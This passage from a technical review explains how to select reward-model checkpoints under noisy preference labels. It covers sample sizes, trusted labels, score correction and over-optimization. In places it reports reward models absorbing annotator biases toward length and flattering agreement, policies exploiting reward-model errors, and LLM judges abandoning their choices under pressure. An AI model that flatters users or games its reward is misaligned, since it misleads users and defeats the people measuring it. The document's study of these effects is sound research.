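The checkpoint chosen with noisy labels was within a point of the best when the noise was artificial and set at 50%, but 2.1, 3.6 and 8.8 points below it when the errors were natural. Those gaps somewhat overstate the harm from noisy labels, because the best epoch scored highest partly by luck on the test set. Choosing with noisy labels still recovered 13 of the 15 points that the model lost on DRTiD by the end of training. DRTiD's noisy labels came from people who were less expert than the doctors who checked them.

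On CheXpert, selecting a checkpoint by noisy accuracy was worse than not selecting one at all. The label errors are probably systematic. Software took the noisy labels from the text of the reports, and Ma and colleagues followed the usual practice of recording uncertain findings as absent. The radiologists who labeled the test set counted uncertain but likely findings as present. A model that learns to mark such findings as absent therefore gains accuracy on the noisy labels but loses it on the radiologists' labels. Chance may also have played a part, because the test set may have been small. Many of the printed CheXpert scores are whole multiples of 1/274, which suggests only about 274 images.

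The benchmark also covers ten training methods designed for noisy labels. Across these methods and cross-entropy on the three real-world datasets, the checkpoint chosen on noisy labels was less accurate than the last epochs in 13 of 33 cases. The largest loss was the 2.8 points on CheXpert, and the largest gain was over 13 points. Choosing by noisy accuracy therefore seems worthwhile when a long run is likely to overfit, even though it often doesn't help. It is less useful for a reward model that trains for one or two epochs, because there is less overfitting to avoid.

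### Text with labels from rules

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest failure, using text and a pretrained language model, RoBERTa. The training labels came from weak sources such as heuristic rules. On eight English datasets, the researchers compared three ways of choosing a model's training settings, including when to stop: using correct validation labels, using validation labels from the same weak sources, and picking settings at random without validation.

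With correct labels, every training method tested produced models more accurate than the rules. With labels from the rules, the models were barely more accurate than the rules and no better than models with randomly chosen settings. The experiment combines the choice of stopping point with the choice of other settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect on checkpoint choice.

The covariance formula shows why selection can become useless here. A fixed rule always makes the same mistake on the same text, so ρ(x) is either 0 or 1. Suppose the rule is right on 80% of items. A model that copies it perfectly has a noisy accuracy of 100% and a target accuracy of 80%, while a perfect model has a noisy accuracy of 80% and a target accuracy of 100%. The more closely annotators follow a simple rule, the more selecting on their labels favors a model that has learned it. The problem was milder in OpenAI's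 weak-to-strong experiments, where using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training still helped somewhat.

### Where human preferences are likely to fail

Preference labels meet some of the premises. Their average error rate is almost certainly below one half, even in HH-RLHF. Each pair has only one wrong answer, which rules out the problem with the decision trees. When neither response is better and people choose at random, the pair has zero weight, so such pairs shrink the differences between checkpoints without reversing them.

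As Pan and colleagues argue, the error rate in preference labels varies from one comparison to another, so the assumption of a uniform error rate is the first to fail. This alone could make accuracy on noisy labels understate the quality of a checkpoint that has improved on hard comparisons, as in the example of stopping too soon.

A more serious problem is that annotators and reward models favor the same features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects evidence on length, cites one estimate that a preference for longer responses reproduces about 57% of the human choices in two datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. This preference is modest, and part of it must be legitimate because longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user needs. But many studies of reward models, from the earliest to recent ones, have found that scores also rise with length regardless of content. If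 this tendency strengthens during training, the covariance changes in a way that makes a worse checkpoint look better.

The same paper describes two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered the models' accuracy on human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length matters and annotators favor the longer response. Accuracy on these noisy labels can't show whether the methods removed a bias or made the models worse at judging responses, because either would lower it.

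Bias toward agreeing with the user is another candidate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers pairs in which one response agrees with a user's mistaken view and the other is true. Annotators may prefer the first because it feels more supportive or because they share the mistake. If shared mistakes are the main cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, and labels from someone else would be better for choosing a checkpoint.

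The evidence that annotators generally behave this way is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined up to 50,000 examples from each of three human preference datasets and found evidence that weakens the claim that annotators simply reward agreement. Their preference for responses that validated the user depended on the content of the user's claim and whether it was valid. Any bias toward agreement is therefore probably concentrated in certain kinds of comparison.

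A small group of comparisons can still decide which of two similarly accurate checkpoints is selected. Suppose that the user makes a false claim in 2% of held-out comparisons, and that 80% of the labels on those comparisons wrongly favor agreement. A checkpoint that gets all of them wrong scores 2 points lower on target accuracy, but 1.2 points higher on noisy accuracy, than one that gets them all right. If the two differ little elsewhere, selecting by noisy accuracy will favor the worse checkpoint. That checkpoint prefers flattery in every such case, which the 2-point drop in overall target accuracy does not show.

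Without any labels, a team can limit how much accuracy it might lose by choosing the worse of two checkpoints. It only needs to measure the share of held-out comparisons on which the two rank the responses differently, because their target accuracies can't differ by more than that share. If they disagree on 1% of comparisons, the worse checkpoint is at most one point less accurate on comparisons of that kind. If they disagree on 12%, the gap could be much larger, and the team should look at what the comparisons in dispute have in common before using the labels to choose.

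## How many held-out labels are needed and what trusted ones add

How often two checkpoints disagree on held-out comparisons also determines how many labels a team needs to tell which is better. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so when the checkpoints disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. When they agree, both match it or neither does, so the label doesn't help the team choose between them.

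### Comparing two checkpoints

Let d be the share of items on which the two checkpoints disagree and D the difference in their target accuracy. An item scores +1 if only the better checkpoint matches the recorded label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if they agree. Dorner and Hardt (*Don't Label Twice*, 2024) call this score the gap indicator, because its average over n items is the gap in accuracy on the noisy labels.

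Under symmetric noise with error rate e, the expected gap is (1 − 2e)D, by the formula for noisy accuracy. The variance of the score is d − (1 − 2e)²D², which is close to d when the gap is small, so the standard error of the average is about √(d/n). Setting the expected gap equal to z standard errors gives

(1 − 2e)D = z√(d/n), and therefore n = z²d / ((1 − 2e)²D²).

If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of items and differ by 2 points in target accuracy, only the better one is right on 6% of all items, and only the other is right on 4%. With z = 1.96, the formula gives about 960 clean labels, or 2,670 with 20% symmetric noise.

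A z of 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the expected gap is at the threshold, the measured gap will fall short of it half the time, so 960 clean labels give a statistical power of only 50%. For 80% power, z has to be 2.80, which roughly doubles the number of labels. But a team that has to keep one of two checkpoints can keep the one with the higher score even if the gap isn't significant, and with 960 clean labels that will be the better one 97.5% of the time.

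| Goal (d = 10%, D = 2 points) | No errors | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better checkpoint 80% of the time | 180 | 280 | 490 | 1,110 | 4,430 |
| Pick the better checkpoint 97.5% of the time | 960 | 1,500 | 2,670 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
| Find a significant difference 80% of the time | 1,960 | 3,070 | 5,450 | 12,260 | 49,050 |

Small differences take many labels to detect because the number needed is inversely proportional to D². With the same 10% disagreement and z = 1.96, detecting a one-point difference takes 3,840 clean labels, or 10,670 with 20% noise. If a late checkpoint has collapsed, losing 10 points and disagreeing with an earlier one on 20% of items, 77 clean labels are enough to detect it, or about 213 with 20% noise.

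These numbers assume that both checkpoints answer the same items and that the team analyzes the difference item by item. Computing a separate margin of error for each checkpoint, as if the two scores were independent, overstates the uncertainty in the difference. With 960 clean labels and accuracies of 78% and 80%, it gives the difference a margin of 3.6 points, when the real margin is 2.0.

Most of the items in the formula's total don't need a label. A team can run both checkpoints on 960 unlabeled comparisons and send an annotator only the 96 or so on which they disagree. At 20% noise, it would need labels for about 267 of 2,670 comparisons. The team can then tell which checkpoint is better, but not how accurate either is overall.

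Labeling more items once is more efficient than collecting several votes on each item. If each vote has a 20% error rate, the majority of three independent votes is wrong 10.4% of the time. Using three votes per item therefore cuts the number of items needed from 2,670 to 1,530 but raises the number of votes from 2,670 to about 4,600. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is better whenever the budget is large enough. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

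Their proof assumes that labels are at least as accurate on items only the better model gets right as on items only the worse model gets right. The assumption fails if the worse checkpoint has learned the annotators' mistakes, and then extra votes can help. In the earlier example with a 40% error rate on misleading items, noisy accuracy ranked the worse checkpoint higher, and five independent votes per item would be just enough to correct the order. At an 80% error rate, extra votes would only make the worse checkpoint look better.

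### Choosing among many checkpoints

With twenty checkpoints, any of the other nineteen could score higher than the best one by luck. Dorner and Hardt bound this risk by adding up the chances of each lucky win. If every other checkpoint is 2 points worse than the best and disagrees with it on 10% of items, keeping the total risk at 2.5% takes about 2,260 clean labels, compared with 960 when there are only two checkpoints. The increase is modest because the chance of a lucky win falls exponentially as the number of labels grows.

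Luck also inflates the top checkpoint's score. If ten checkpoints are equally accurate and each pair disagrees on 10% of 1,000 held-out comparisons, the highest score will on average be about 1.1 points above their shared accuracy. If the labels have 20% noise, converting noisy accuracy to target accuracy divides this excess by 0.6, raising it to 1.8 points.

Measuring the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set avoids the upward bias that selection gives its validation score, but it doesn't improve the choice. It also doesn't reveal systematic labeling errors if the same annotators labeled both sets. If the team picks another checkpoint because it dislikes the test result, the test set has become part of the selection.

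Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much selecting a checkpoint inflates its apparent gain on real training runs. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. Over 75 runs and 200 random splits, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for selection, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

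### How much selection gained in practice

The main purpose of the study was to find out how much a larger validation set improves the choice of checkpoint. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights to reproduce worked answers. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 10 to 31 candidates per run. The accuracy of the best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points. The candidates and test questions stayed fixed while the researchers varied the number of validation examples and compared three selection signals:

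- **Generated accuracy** is the share of validation questions for which the checkpoint writes the correct final answer.
- **Checkpoint agreement** needs no labels. For each question, the software finds the most common answer among all checkpoints in the run, then favors the checkpoint that most often gives it.
- **Validation loss** is the average negative log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the reference answers.

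The main analysis covers 60 runs on mathematics problems, with validation sets of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 305 to 313 examples. The researchers averaged the results over 200 random orderings of the examples. They also trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, using a procedure they had fixed beforehand, and reanalyzed 12 of the mathematics runs using a larger set of grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table gives differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The last two columns are for the largest validation set.

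| Runs and validation sizes | Signal | Gain from more data | Gain over validation loss | Gain over final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 32 to about 310 | Accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| | Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| | Loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
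| Commonsense, 32 to 1,024 | Accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| | Agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| | Loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| GSM8K, 32 to 1,024 | Accuracy | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |
| | Agreement | +0.10 (−0.29 to 0.31) | +0.14 (−0.94 to 0.80) | +0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |
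| | Loss | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.12) | – | −0.10 (−0.97 to 1.36) |

More validation data improved selection by accuracy in all three analyses. In the first two, selection by accuracy or agreement clearly beat selection by validation loss. But neither signal reliably beat the final checkpoint, so most of their advantage came from avoiding the bad checkpoints that validation loss selected. Chang and colleagues consider it unresolved whether either signal improves on the final checkpoint, and they warn against concluding that neither does. In the main mathematics runs, though, the intervals make an average gain of more than about 0.4 points unlikely. Results also varied across the 19 configurations, with selection by accuracy beating the final checkpoint in 9 and losing to it in 10.

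This is probably partly because there was little to gain. The learning rate declined steadily in these runs, which tends to favor late checkpoints. On the full test set, the best checkpoint in each run beat the final one by an average of 0.97 points, and some of that was luck. The validation sets were also too small to detect such a difference reliably. If two checkpoints are one point apart and disagree on 10% of examples, picking the better one 97.5% of the time would take nearly 4,000 clean labels.

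The result comes from mathematics and commonsense questions, which have reliable answers, so it may not hold for reward models trained on noisy preferences. Wrong training labels can make the final checkpoint much worse than an earlier one, so selection can help more. But noise in the held-out labels makes selection less reliable: 310 labels with 20% symmetric noise are only about as useful as 112 clean ones. Checkpoint agreement avoids that problem, but it favors whatever most checkpoints in the run have learned. If most of them prefer longer answers, it will tend to select one that does too.

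### What a trusted label is worth

The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² for training under symmetric noise also applies to comparing checkpoints, so at 20% noise one trusted label is worth 2.8 ordinary ones. If an expert's label costs ten times as much as a crowdworker's, it is a better buy only when crowdworkers are wrong more than 34% of the time. For most datasets with scattered errors, a team that only wants to rank checkpoints should therefore probably buy more ordinary labels.

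Collecting more ordinary labels can't correct systematic error. In the earlier example with misleading items, the late checkpoint was 3.2 points worse than the early one but scored 4.4 points higher on noisy labels. If the two checkpoints disagree on 10% of comparisons, 1,000 noisy labels would put that false lead at more than four standard errors, and more noisy labels would make the team surer of the wrong choice. Trusted labels for about 375 comparisons would identify the better checkpoint 97.5% of the time. Experts would need to label only the 38 or so comparisons on which the checkpoints disagree.

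High overall agreement between annotators and experts doesn't rule out this kind of failure. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show that a labeler who agrees with the correct scores 90% of the time can still get a model's score wrong by 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, the labeler can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

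They also prove that noisy labels can reverse a ranking completely. This happens when every checkpoint is right on all the items that the annotators labeled correctly. The checkpoints can then differ only on mislabeled items, where each correct answer counts as a mistake, so better checkpoints have lower noisy accuracy. Real reward models won't meet this condition exactly, but the closer they come to it, the less useful the annotators' labels are for selection.

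A team needs trusted labels or some other outside check to detect systematic error. It can build comparisons with a known answer, for example by inserting a wrong dosage into a correct medical response, or collect labels from people who are unlikely to share the original labelers' mistakes. Even a small trusted set can help the team choose when to stop training. In image experiments with 40% artificial label noise, Song and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest error on a small, correctly labeled validation set came fairly close to the ideal stopping point.

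### Selecting with trusted labels or training on them

Trusted labels might help more as training data than for selection. Zhu and colleagues tested this in the study that found labels from heuristic rules useless for choosing training settings. The benefit of correct validation labels for selection usually levelled off at about 30 per class. When they instead fine-tuned a model directly on the correct labels, 10 to 20 per class were enough to match or beat COSINE on most of the classification datasets. COSINE is a sophisticated method that trained on all the rule-generated labels and used the correct ones only for selection.

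The same correct labels can be used for both selection and training. Zhu and colleagues also trained models on the rules' labels, used the correct labels to select among them, and then continued training on the correct labels. The extra training improved most models, even with only five correct labels per class. It helped most when about half of the correct labels contradicted the rules, and much less when more than 70% agreed with them. With 50 correct labels per class, however, starting with the rules' labels gained less than 1% on six of the eight datasets compared with training on the correct labels alone.

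Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that this last result depended on easy datasets. They reproduced it on existing benchmarks, where fewer than 200 correct labels were usually enough to make the noisy ones unnecessary. They then tested tasks with more classes, rarer classes or specialist content, and wrote the labeling rules more carefully. On two of these tasks, it took more than 1,000 correct labels to match training that used the noisy ones.

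| Task and measure | Correct labels | Trained on correct labels only | Trained on noisy, then correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair contract terms, F1 | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins, accuracy | 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| | 1,607 | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| Requests to a voice assistant, accuracy | 127 | 75.3% | 81.1% |
| | 2,033 | 89.8% | 89.9% |

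The contract task most resembles training a safety classifier, because over 90% of its sentences belong to one class and the sentences of interest are rare. On this task, the noisy labels were still useful when the correct ones ran out. Zhang and colleagues also used their correct labels twice, first to decide when to stop training on noisy labels and then as training data.

Both studies used small language models and labels generated by rules, so they are only indirect evidence about human preferences. For a reward model, the answer probably depends on the kind of error. With 100,000 comparisons at 20% symmetric noise, 500 trusted comparisons carry about as much information as 1,400 ordinary ones, so training on them would change little. But if the annotators share a bias, a final stage of training on 500 trusted comparisons that contradict that bias could teach the model something the other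 100,000 can't. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* notes that in practice neither the number of labels nor their quality is fixed, so a team has to trade one against the other.

A team can reasonably use its trusted labels to select a checkpoint and then train that checkpoint briefly on them. After that, it can't use the same labels to tell which of the newer checkpoints is best. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by training for a fixed 6,000 steps, and found that overfitting to the correct labels didn't harm accuracy on new items. A team following this plan should still keep some trusted labels out of both stages to check whether the extra training helped.

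### Correcting noisy scores

A team can also use a small trusted set to correct scores from a large noisy one. For a safety classifier, the correction can start from an error matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label given the correct one. For example, the moderators described earlier pass 20% of unsafe prompts and block 5% of safe ones. Suppose a later checkpoint flags everything an earlier one does plus another 4.5% of all prompts. Moderators marked 2.1 points of that 4.5% as unsafe and 2.4 as safe, so the extra flags look like a net loss.

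Let U and S be the truly unsafe and safe parts of the extra flags, in points. Then

U + S = 4.5 and 0.80U + 0.05S = 2.1,

which gives U = 2.5 and S = 2.0. The later checkpoint is half a point better, and the correction has reversed the noisy ranking. But if the team believed that moderators pass only 10% of unsafe prompts, it would replace 0.80 with 0.90 and get U = 2.2 and S = 2.3, which favors the worse checkpoint. Such a mistake is easy to make. With 30 trusted unsafe prompts, the team would estimate the rate at 10% or lower about one time in eight. The method also assumes that the error rate depends only on the correct label, which is doubtful when some kinds of unsafe prompt are much harder to recognize than others.

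For reward models, a team can instead estimate how often the noisy labels give the right verdict on a checkpoint's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for labels written by a language model, and the arithmetic is the same for human labels. Let q₁ be the chance that a correct answer matches the noisy label, and q₀ the chance that a wrong answer doesn't. Noisy accuracy is then N = Tq₁ + (1 − T)(1 − q₀), and solving for target accuracy gives

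T = (N + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

The paper estimates q₁ and q₀ on a trusted set, and its confidence intervals include the uncertainty from both sets. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses similar estimates in a statistical test that limits the risk of a false positive.

Correcting every checkpoint's score with the same pair of rates can't improve the choice, because the corrected score rises linearly with the noisy one as long as q₁ + q₀ is above 1, so the ranking stays the same. The correction can also enlarge a false lead. In the example with misleading items, q₁ is 84% and q₀ is 77% for the early checkpoint. For the late one, which has learned the annotators' mistake, the rates are 88% and 62%. Applying the early checkpoint's rates to both increases the late one's false lead from 4.4 points to 7.2 and gives it a corrected accuracy of 90.7%, when its true accuracy is 80.3%.

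*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a real case of this kind in a study of biology questions. The labels barely distinguished one model's right answers from its wrong ones, and several correction methods ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. The paper recommends reporting how much label quality differs between models, and says that using one set of error rates for all models needs a specific justification.

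A safer correction, which Dorner, Nastl and Hardt analyze, makes no assumption about the pattern of errors. For each checkpoint, the team computes accuracy against the noisy labels on the large set, then adds the average difference between the trusted and noisy scores (trusted minus noisy) on the small set. The result is unbiased if the trusted items are a random sample. An adjustable weight on the noisy data keeps the corrected estimate from being less precise than one based on the trusted labels alone.

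Dorner and colleagues proved, however, that this method can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed if the labeler is no more accurate than the model under test, no matter how many noisy labels there are. In their experiments, the saving exceeded half only when strong language models judged much weaker ones. The saving is smaller still when comparing two checkpoints at 20% symmetric noise. By the same variance formula, unlimited noisy labels would reduce the 960 trusted comparisons to about 615. At 40% noise, they would save only 4%.

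Correcting for a suspected bias is riskier without first checking that it is one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusts a language model's judgments for their preference for longer text. This helped on LLMBar, a benchmark whose human labels don't share that preference. But on a set of news summaries, where longer summaries tended to get higher human quality scores, the adjustment lowered the method's success at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. Before removing the effect of length from its validation scores, a team should use trusted labels to find out how much of that effect is legitimate.

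## Which measurement identifies a useful reward model

Even with perfect labels, different metrics computed on the same held-out set can rank checkpoints in different orders. The usual metrics are validation loss, average reward margin and accuracy, called pairwise accuracy when each item is a pair of responses. All three are proxies for what the team wants, which is a reward model that improves the responses of another language model, called the policy.

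### Loss against accuracy

Suppose that two checkpoints score the same two pairs of responses, and that both pairs have correct labels.

| | Early margin | Early loss | Late margin | Late loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Second pair | −0.2 | 0.80 | −2.0 | 2.13 |
| Average | | 0.80 | | 1.36 |

The early checkpoint ranks both pairs wrongly and the late one gets the first right, so accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, but the average loss also rises. Correcting the first pair lowers its loss by only 0.20, because its margin is close to zero at both checkpoints, while the late checkpoint's greater confidence in the wrong ranking of the second pair adds 1.33. The late checkpoint would have to correct seven pairs like the first to offset the added loss from one pair like the second.

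With noisy labels, the confident "mistake" may be a correct ranking of a mislabeled pair. Under 20% symmetric noise, two checkpoints that rank every pair correctly both have 80% accuracy against the noisy labels. If one has a margin of 1.39 on every pair and the other a margin of 4, validation loss favors the first, at 0.50 versus 0.82, even though both would choose the same response every time.

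A team can remove this particular effect by multiplying each checkpoint's scores by the positive constant that minimizes its validation loss, then comparing the resulting losses. This rescaling doesn't change a checkpoint's rankings. Both checkpoints in the example would end up with a loss of 0.50. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) rescaled their reward models in a similar way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

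Rescaled loss has an advantage over accuracy because it reflects how close each call was. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss were equally good at choosing among 1,000 responses, whatever their size and amount of training data. But their labels contained no errors, and Chang and colleagues found that validation loss picked worse checkpoints than accuracy did, which is a reason not to rely on loss alone.

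### The choice-blindness study

The reward margin is more obviously flawed, because doubling every score doubles it. Wu (2026) nevertheless argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that bad labels do damage that shows up in the margin but not in accuracy.

The study first had 50 crowdworkers each compare 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, a page showed them the response they had picked and asked for a reason. On four of these pages, the software showed the other response instead and labeled it as their choice. The crowdworkers did not notice, or at least did not object to, 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four.

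Participants who didn't object to a swap weren't necessarily persuaded by it. In 21% of the swaps, the person's explanation described the substituted response, but in 34.5% it still described the one they had chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to classify. The page also showed only one response, while professional annotation tools often display both. The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain a recorded choice is a poor way to catch misclicks and software errors, but it doesn't show that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. The participants' original choices matched HH-RLHF's labels only 56% of the time, which fits the other evidence that this dataset is noisy.

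Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. When the experimenter calmly told them that they had preferred the response they had rejected, nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. When the experimenter urged them to reconsider, the median model abandoned its choice 91% of the time. Labels would therefore still be unstable if language models replaced people.

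Wu randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training labels to test how unstable labels affect a reward model. At each level, Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million weights) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) for one epoch. DeBERTa's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%. Its average margin shrank much faster. According to a fitted curve, the margin halved with 16.3% of the labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

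The earlier formula for the best margin implies that random flips below 50% shrink the margin without changing the ranking. If a response would otherwise win 80% of the recorded comparisons, flipping 22% of the labels halves its best margin, from 1.39 to 0.70. A well-calibrated model would lose half of its average margin by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and sooner if it started out confident. DeBERTa's 16.3% is within the range expected from this effect alone.

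The drops in accuracy are also larger than they look, because the held-out labels come from HH-RLHF too. If 20% of them are randomly wrong, a drop of 0.9 points in noisy accuracy corresponds to a drop of 1.5 points in target accuracy, and a drop of 4.5 points corresponds to one of 7.5.

Accuracy is a more sensitive measure than the headline of Wu's study suggests. Wu considers a 0.9-point drop unlikely to trigger a quality audit, which is fair if the team sees only the damaged model's score and has nothing to compare it with. But a team choosing among checkpoints can compare them item by item. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the 8,552 test comparisons differently from the clean model. By the formula for comparing two checkpoints, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 0.36 points, so a 0.9-point drop should be significant about 70% of the time. Wu's own item-by-item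 test detected the drop in 64% of trials at 10% flips, and detected a drop in every trial at 20% flips or more.

The correlation between a response's length and its score may be more useful for choosing a checkpoint. It rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. With half of them flipped, the rank correlation was 0.39. A team can compute the correlation for every checkpoint without any labels. A rise during training can help the team decide which checkpoints to test with its trusted labels, though it doesn't prove that the model is getting worse.

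Wu also compared flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins against flipping those on the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. This is hard to reconcile with the work by Wang, Zheng and colleagues on preference strength, where many labels on the lowest-scoring pairs already looked wrong, so reversing them should have helped. The result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a labeling policy on it.

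The study's last experiment used the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and an undamaged reward model judged the selected responses. Selection by the clean model raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and when 50% were flipped, selection was no better than picking at random.

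The "gold" judge was the reward model trained with 0% flips, so it learned from HH-RLHF's original noisy labels. If those labels favor longer answers, the judge also scores longer answers higher. The experiment therefore measures how far the models trained with flipped labels depart from a model of the same annotators, and can't show how much worse the chosen responses are for a user. The 0.335 is also in the judge's units, so it can't be compared with gains in other studies.

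Every reward model in the experiment, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its chosen responses higher scores as N increased. This happens because the highest of 64 scores is usually above the highest of four, whether or not the scores reflect quality. A reward model's scores for its own selections therefore can't be used to validate it.

### Overfitting and over-optimization

Overfitting and over-optimization can both make a reward model's scores misleading. Overfitting happens while the reward model is training, so an earlier checkpoint may avoid it. Over-optimization happens later, when a policy is optimized against the frozen reward model. The more the policy is optimized for high scores, the more it produces responses that the reward model overrates. This can happen even if the reward model never overfitted, because every reward model makes some errors.

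Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization by letting a large reward model, called the gold model, play the part of human judges. It labeled comparisons for smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers then selected or trained responses using a proxy's scores while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d for its square root, the gold score followed

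best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly its errors catch up. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

These curves can cross, so the better checkpoint may depend on how hard the team intends to optimize. Suppose one checkpoint has α = 1.0 and β = 0.2, and another has α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. With N = 4, the first scores slightly higher, 0.67 to 0.65, but with N = 64, the second scores higher, 1.29 to 1.15. A best-of-N test should therefore use an N at least as large as the team plans to use in practice.

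Some loss from optimization is unavoidable. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. The proxy therefore overestimates how good high-scoring responses are, but a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved, because the gold score fell in their experiments.

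They also trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one, which didn't change the gold score. One epoch on four times as much data did substantially better. The extra epochs did no harm, but the labels were noiseless, so the model had no wrong ones to memorize.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

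σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data help only slowly. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the data term from 5.3 to 7.6, and the largest possible gain by about 20%.

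The same ceiling holds when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with random errors, though noise reduces the method's guaranteed gain. The square-root-of-logarithm form also fitted the experiments well, with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of all others, which leaves out most of what a real reward model learns. The formula is therefore better for judging how a KL budget should grow with the dataset than for calculating the budget itself.

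A team therefore has to choose two stopping points, one for the reward model and one for the policy. If the policy's quality peaks and then declines, the first thing to try is an earlier policy checkpoint. Using several reward models together can also reduce over-optimization.

### From accuracy to policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy optimized against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy against the gold model. They also measured how much the policy improved when optimized against the proxy, as a share of its improvement when optimized against the gold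 model.

The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm). Accuracy was informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. A common measure of calibration, which checks whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right, had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is another reason not to choose between checkpoints by confidence.

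Checkpoints from a single run are usually closer in quality than models trained with very different amounts of label noise, so accuracy probably predicts their usefulness less well. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on the first tenth of the data, another on the first two tenths, and so on. Checkpoints within a first epoch differ in much the same way. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results significantly less well for these models than for models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, possibly because their accuracies were so similar.

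The choice of held-out comparisons also affected how well accuracy predicted the result. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, the result had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Comparisons between a middling and a poor response were the most informative for best-of-N. For PPO, which pushes the policy further, comparisons between an excellent and a middling response worked better. Ranking more than two responses per prompt helped somewhat, but for a fixed number of annotator judgments, the advantage soon faded for best-of-N and was insignificant for PPO.

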